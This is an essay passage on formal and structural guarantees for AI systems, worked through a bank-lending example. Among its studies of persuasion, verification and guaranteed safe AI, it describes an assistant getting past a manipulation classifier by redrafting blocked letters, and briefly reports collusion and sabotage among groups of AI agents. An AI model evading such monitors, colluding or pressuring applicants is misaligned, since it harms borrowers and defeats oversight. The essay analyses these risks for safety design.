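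*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, suggests that personalization has a small effect on persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The experiments tested three ways of using personal information. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, some had been trained on conversations that included such details, and some used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

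The model's instructions mattered more than its access to personal data. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. On these figures, removing personal data would reduce the persuasive effect by only about a twentieth. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

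Later work has not settled whether personalization makes messages more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting and cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made an everyday decision in a fictional setting where an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people tend to side with the assistant over the expert even when the assistant has no information about them.

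Most of this research measures opinions after a single conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one had neither. Personalization did not make people feel closer to the model or accept more of its impossible suggestions. People who used the version with memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

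These averages are somewhat reassuring, but they do not cover the case that worries people most. Salvi, Hackenburg and their colleagues gave models demographic facts and political opinions, and measured changes in political views. A lender, by contrast, may know that an applicant has just lost a job or a spouse, and wants the applicant to sign a contract. The average effect can also be small even if the effects on a few vulnerable people are large.

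### A letter writer that cannot see the file

A bank has to know an applicant's income to judge whether a loan is affordable, so it cannot withhold personal data from the whole lending process. It can still limit which components see the data. One component reads the file and chooses one of four loans and one of sixteen standard reasons. A separate language model writes the letter from those two choices alone. The first component serves as Rushby's downgrader and can pass on 4 × 16 = 64 different messages, or six bits of information about the applicant.

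Let c be the message and x and x′ the files of two applicants who receive the same message. Then for every θ of the letter-writing model,

P(letter | c, x) = P(letter | c, x′).

No training can make this model pressure a recently widowed applicant more than any other applicant with the same loan and reason. Unlike a path-specific objective, the barrier also holds if the sales department later tells the model to exploit people's weaknesses, because the model would still have only the six bits to work with.

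The barrier would not prevent several other kinds of pressure:

- The model can frighten every applicant equally. The experiments suggest that this general persuasion is most of the danger.
- If the model reads applicants' replies, it can learn about them from what they write. The barrier would have to cover the conversation as well as the file.
- The 64 messages can stand in for personal traits, as postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. If a loan for people with irregular incomes goes mostly to applicants in financial trouble, the model can learn to treat them as desperate.
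- If the component that chooses is also trained to raise acceptances, it may learn to use the messages as signals, much as the model in the loan experiment on myopic training passed on nationality through a summary. A fixed rule for choosing avoids this.

The restriction reduces capability more when the letter needs to say more. Akbulut and colleagues found no detectable difference in how useful people considered personalized and ordinary models, but their participants could describe their situation in the conversation. An applicant who receives one of sixteen standard reasons may not learn which entry in the file led to a refusal or how to correct it. A letter writer that cannot see the file also cannot suggest delaying repayments until a seasonal worker's wages arrive, or notice that an applicant is seriously ill and should speak to a debt adviser before borrowing more. The bank could add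 messages for such cases, but each addition would also give the letter writer more it could use to pressure applicants.

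## What structure cannot decide

The bank can keep an applicant's file away from the letter writer without defining manipulation, but it needs a definition to forbid manipulative letters. Such a rule protects applicants only as well as its labelling function recognizes manipulation.

### When the labels are learned

The rest of such a system can be completely precise. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose making moral rules a checkable part of how developers train and run AI systems, and demonstrate the reasoning in a short program. Each rule has a test that returns yes or no for a proposed action. It also has a priority and may be marked as hard. Their example list runs as follows:

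| Rule | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protect life | 100 |
| Avoid serious harm | 90 |
| Do not discriminate | Hard |
| Respect autonomy | 70 |
| Do not manipulate | 60 |
| Be truthful | 50 |
| Protect privacy | 40 |
| Keep commitments | 30 |

To compare two actions, the program first checks the hard rules and rejects an action that breaks one if the alternative breaks none. Otherwise, it counts each action's violations at each priority level, starting from the highest, and prefers the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. If the counts are equal at every level, the program reports that the rules do not decide the case.

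In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. The truth would endanger a life, while a lie would break the rule on truthfulness, and the program prefers the lie. Nobody had to write an exception for attackers, and the output still records the lie as a violation. The scheme is crude in places. Because each test returns only yes or no, endangering one person counts the same as endangering a thousand.

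Another example concerns an assistant that can either apply misleading emotional pressure or state the facts and leave the choice to the user. The program selects the second option, but only because its input already describes the first as manipulative. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the program cannot establish whether such a description fits a real conversation. If it does not, the program's decision can be formally correct and still wrong.

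Consider a letter reminding an applicant that a new boiler costs 3,000 dollars. Whether this is advice or pressure depends on the applicant's savings, the state of the boiler and what the applicant will infer. Nobody has written a complete test for such things, so designers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. If θ stands for the assistant's parameters and φ for the classifier's, the guarantee becomes:

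*For every θ, the assistant sends no letter that the classifier with parameters φ labels manipulative.*

The learned values are now in the classifier instead of the assistant. This is still an improvement, because the bank can freeze the classifier, test it separately and train it without rewarding it for accepted loans. But the assistant may find the classifier's mistakes by redrafting each blocked letter until one passes. If the classifier misses 5% of manipulative letters and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 manipulative drafts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

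The bank could instead write narrower rules with exact tests, such as a ban on mentioning any deadline that is not in the contract. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. It places handwritten rules for limited properties at level 3 and logical rules that rely on neural networks to interpret human concepts at level 4. Level 4 ranks higher despite its dependence on learned labels because a ban on manipulation would stop every manipulative trick if the classifier never made a mistake, while a ban on invented deadlines reliably stops only one.

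### What no checker can do for every program

Even with perfect labels, checking that a system always obeys the rule would remain a problem. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

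*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves a version of this for harm. The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

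Now suppose that a program called Harm could always tell whether another program would harm people. For any program T and input I, a programmer could write a third program that does two things:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

This program reaches the second step only if T stops. Harm's output for it would therefore determine whether T stops, for any T and I. Turing showed that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

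The proof shows that no single checker can always finish and be right about every program, but a cautious checker that rejects whatever it cannot analyse is still possible. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that also stops some harmless actions does not meet this definition. It can still prevent all the harm, though undecidability then makes the system less capable. The shield that made the lending assistant request a review early was cautious in this way, since waiting would usually have been harmless.

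Designers can also restrict themselves to programs they know how to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the theorem is about arbitrary programs. If designers start from parts that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of systems that have it. The monotonic credit model is a small example, because a sum of curves that never fall never falls either.

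Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs and rejected them for superintelligence, by which they mean a machine far more intelligent than any person. Such a machine would run on a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The language is not a serious obstacle, since many programs in general-purpose languages are easy to check, and even a complicated one can be feasible to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which people proved correct with enormous effort. The input is a harder problem, and would remain one even if every program were checkable, because a proof about what a machine will do to the world needs a description of the world.

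An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always stops. A checker could in principle try every input, but a 1,000-character text at 8 bits per character has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the outputs, using a judge function that checks each one and replaces it with an approved output if it fails. This works for any network that stops, whatever it has learned, but they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

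An agent runs a network in a loop that might never end. In the 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole system to stop after a limited number of steps, in one of about 32 final states that specialists could examine by hand. They add that this makes it possible to decide whether the system is aligned with human values but does not make it aligned.

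*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem that artificial agents are inherently unable to predict the outcome of their own algorithms. This overstates the theorem, because we can know in advance that a program with a fixed number of steps will finish. Turing also remarked that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine, so people who follow rules face the same limit.

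### Helping, honesty and good motives

Most of the mechanisms described so far restrict what a system does, and a system that does nothing would satisfy many of them. People also expect a good lender to help its customers, be honest with them and mean well.

Immanuel Kant called helping others an imperfect duty, one that requires people to make the happiness of others one of their aims but leaves open whom to help and how much. A structure can guarantee specific helpful acts. The bank's software can add the address of a free debt adviser to every refusal and answer every appeal within ten days, but its structure cannot ensure that the answer helps the person who appealed. If the designers demand the most helpful answer, they need a measure of helpfulness, which they must either write by hand or have the system learn.

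Even with an agreed measure, no system could consider everyone it affects. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) represent a moral situation as a network with a node for each party and an arrow wherever one party directly affects another. They define breadth as the number of nodes plus the number of arrows, and depth as the number of steps ahead that the agent looks. If everyone affects everyone else, four people give a breadth of 4 + 12 = 16, and ten people give 10 + 90 = 100. An agent with limited computing power has to trade breadth against depth.

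An agent can save effort by merging people into groups, but it must then treat everyone in a group identically. If a bank merges all seasonal workers, they get the same repayment schedule whether their wages arrive in June or December. Kanwal and colleagues take the measure of welfare as given, so their framework can show how much welfare such a shortcut loses, but not whose interests matter.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, suggests that structure can at least force a system to state, before it acts, how far ahead and for whom it counts consequences, and which losses nobody could undo. A lending assistant would then have to record who else depends on an applicant's income, though it could still record the wrong people. Chang leaves the formal specification and testing to later work, and claims only to describe the part of wisdom that architecture can supply. He also rejects harmlessness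 as a universal rule, because in hard cases every available action does some harm.

Honesty looks easier to build in. In *Formal Raising*, the rule on truthfulness forbids deliberately communicating anything that the system believes to be false. A designer could approximate this with a register of statements, each marked true, false or unknown, and a gate that blocks any letter containing a statement marked false. If the gate recognizes statements correctly, then for every θ the assistant never asserts what the register marks as false. That is still a long way from honesty:

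- A false statement passes if nobody has checked it. If the component that marks statements earns reward for accepted loans, it can gain by leaving profitable falsehoods unmarked.
- "Most of our customers repay without difficulty" may be true and still mislead an applicant whose chances are poor.
- The letter may leave out a fee that the applicant would want to know about.
- "What would your family do if you lost your job?" asserts nothing.

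A stricter gate would let through only statements marked true. This closes the first gap, but the assistant could then say only what is already in the register, and it could still choose true statements that mislead. The bank can do better on a few important facts. If ordinary software copies the interest rate, the fees and the total cost from the contract into a fixed box at the top of each letter, the language model cannot misstate those figures there, whatever its settings. It could still contradict them or play them down in the text below.

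Good motives are even harder to guarantee, because a structural guarantee has to hold for every θ. If a system's motives depend on θ, and some settings of θ would make it callous, no structure can guarantee that its motives are good. A designer could choose a network too simple to have motives, such as the credit model, but that would exclude good motives along with bad ones.

Removing a control incentive does not supply a good motive either. A path-specific objective gives the assistant no reason to frighten applicants, but it doesn't make the assistant care whether they are frightened. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because it is good for business. His customers get fair prices, and many people would be content with that from a bank. But a shopkeeper who cared about fairness would also act fairly in situations that no rule or incentive covered.

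### Guarantees that conflict or cancel out

Suppose the bank has refused Ann a loan because her guarantor Ben, who is also a customer, has stopped paying his debts, and Ann asks the assistant why. One rule forbids the assistant to withhold the true reason for a refusal, and another forbids it to reveal one customer's affairs to another. Telling her breaks the second rule, and any other reply, including silence, breaks the first, so the assistant can obey either rule but not both. To avoid the conflict in advance, a shield would have had to prevent the refusal, and two sensible rules about what the assistant may tell customers would have led the bank to make a bad loan.

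Writing rules formally lets software search for conflicts between them before anyone uses the system, but resolving those conflicts takes a moral decision. If both rules in a conflict are hard, the program in *Formal Raising* is meant to report that no admissible action exists. The comparison procedure printed in the paper then ranks the two options by priority, so in a true dilemma a hard rule works like an ordinary one.

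Guarantees can also fail when designers connect two components. Let f be an equivariant policy, so that f(σx) = σf(x) for every rearrangement σ, and let F be a filter applied to its output. The combined system then gives F(f(σx)) = F(σf(x)). For the combined system to be equivariant, this must equal σF(f(x)). It does if F is also equivariant, but otherwise it may not.

A system can treat people differently even when its policy treats them identically, if a filter is applied to the policy's recommendations. For example, a policy might recommend loans for both Ann and Ben when the bank can fund only one. If the filter approves recommendations in list order until the money runs out, whoever is listed first gets the loan. Similarly, a fraud filter that matches names against a watch list can make the system's decisions depend on names even if the model doesn't take names as input.

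Reversing the order of the components can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a designer makes a driving policy symmetric by averaging its actions over an image of the road and its mirror image. One run steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right. A shield would allow either action, but their average goes straight into the obstacle. The shield therefore has to check the final action, and if it replaces that action, it must do so symmetrically.

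In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that noninterference can also fail when two components are joined, even if neither leaks secrets on its own. His result concerned components whose behaviour is not fully determined by their inputs, a description that also fits most language models because they generate text partly at random.

A simplified version of his example has a lending system and an archive. Each publishes whether the number of confidential messages it has handled is odd or even. To hide how many messages Ann has sent, the lending system also sends out a random number of dummy messages, as likely to be odd as even. The archive does the same. Neither published result on its own reveals anything about the confidential messages that came in.

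The leak appears when the two systems are connected so that each sends its dummy messages to the other. If they exchange m messages and Ann sends k to the lending system, the lending system has handled k + m messages and the archive has handled m. With m = 6, the totals are 7 and 6 (one odd, one even) if Ann sends one message, and 8 and 6 (both even) if she sends two. Anyone who compares the two results learns whether Ann sent an odd or even number of messages. Designers therefore cannot assume that a secure part will stay secure inside a larger system. They have to choose a property that survives such connections, such as the stronger condition McCullough proposed.

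A looser form of the same problem can occur in groups of AI agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of its Claude models, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to bad results. Those agents had no structural guarantees to lose, but a bank that connected many assistants would risk both losing such guarantees and seeing these group failures.

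### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think formal methods can go much further than the mechanisms described so far. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that society should run powerful AI only as code that carries a mathematical proof of its own safety, on hardware that cannot run anything else. They point out that a proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find, and one widely used proof checker takes only 300 lines of code. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust, because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood.

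Dalrymple and colleagues give the programme a more cautious form, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure of.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

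Some guarantees need no world model. A proof that reordering loan files leaves the scores unchanged concerns only inputs and outputs, so it holds whatever the applicants later do. Proving that few applicants will take on debts they cannot afford does require a world model, because the result depends on what happens after the loan decision. The shields and constrained MDPs of earlier sections also needed one, either an abstraction or a table of transition probabilities.

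In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) answers that nobody can model the physical world well enough for the strong guarantees these researchers hope for. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs covered only the code. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. About half of all such missions have failed, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

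Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly objects that the biology required is far beyond the state of the art.

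A reader's reply published with Dickson's essay objects that this argument attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make. The proposals include machines that provably cannot produce certain known pathogens, and that requires no simulation of the body. The reply is fair, but the narrower guarantee amounts to a shield against listed pathogens only. It does not cover new pathogens, where a powerful AI system would add most to the danger.

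Dickson also treats the programme as a search for certainty, although its definition allows a bound on the probability of harm. Such bounds can be weak over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that minimum is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

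One reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. Another is that an AI system could cause a catastrophe only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second reply is less convincing for manipulation. An assistant can discover by trial and error that a certain phrase sells loans, without anyone having a model that could rule out every harmful phrase. Finding one way to cause an outcome also takes less knowledge than showing that no way exists.

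Their last reply is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right and is a good reason to build such models, but it does not make the resulting guarantee strong.

People are the hardest part of any model of lending. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. If an applicant's set includes panicking at any letter and signing whatever comes with it, no letter is safe to send. If the designers leave that behaviour out, the proof does not cover the applicants who do panic. Choosing the set means deciding which vulnerable people the bank has to plan for.

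Dickson also argues that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether the proof describes the chatbot they are using. Continuous inspection could show whether it does, though AI companies might not agree to it.

### When proof becomes cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proven code into four steps: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they called the last two the really hard ones and expected AI to make them easy.

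The part about proof has largely come true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in September 2026. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the same task. In November, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that 1,000 agents had formalized the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with a third as much generated text. The second team had a head start: a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they used and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Even so, proof takes far less work than it did.

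This makes several of the mechanisms in earlier sections more practical. A bank could prove that the software enforcing its shields and information labels has no errors, and repeat the proof after every update. It could also search its rules for conflicts such as the one over Ann's guarantor. Failed attempts at proof would also expose assumptions that the designers had forgotten to state. The language model itself is still harder to verify. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary language models with current techniques, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect the proven systems to be conventional code that replaces neural networks.

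But Fermat's theorem was an unusually favourable case, because everyone already agreed on what to prove. The statement fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its version matched the one in the standard Lean library. The proof also needed no model of the physical world. No library contains an agreed definition of a manipulative letter, or a model of how people in debt respond to one. Dickson predicted that AI would help much more with proof than with modelling and specification, and the progress on Fermat's theorem is consistent with that.

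Suppose a bank's lending system needs 10 months of work on its specification and world model and 30 months on code and proof. If AI makes the coding and proof ten times faster, the total falls from 40 months to 13, 10 of which are spent on the specification and world model. AI can draft these too, but people have to check the drafts, since a proof cannot show that the bank has defined "unaffordable" too narrowly. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks the specification allows. For the bank, that would mean consulting borrowers.
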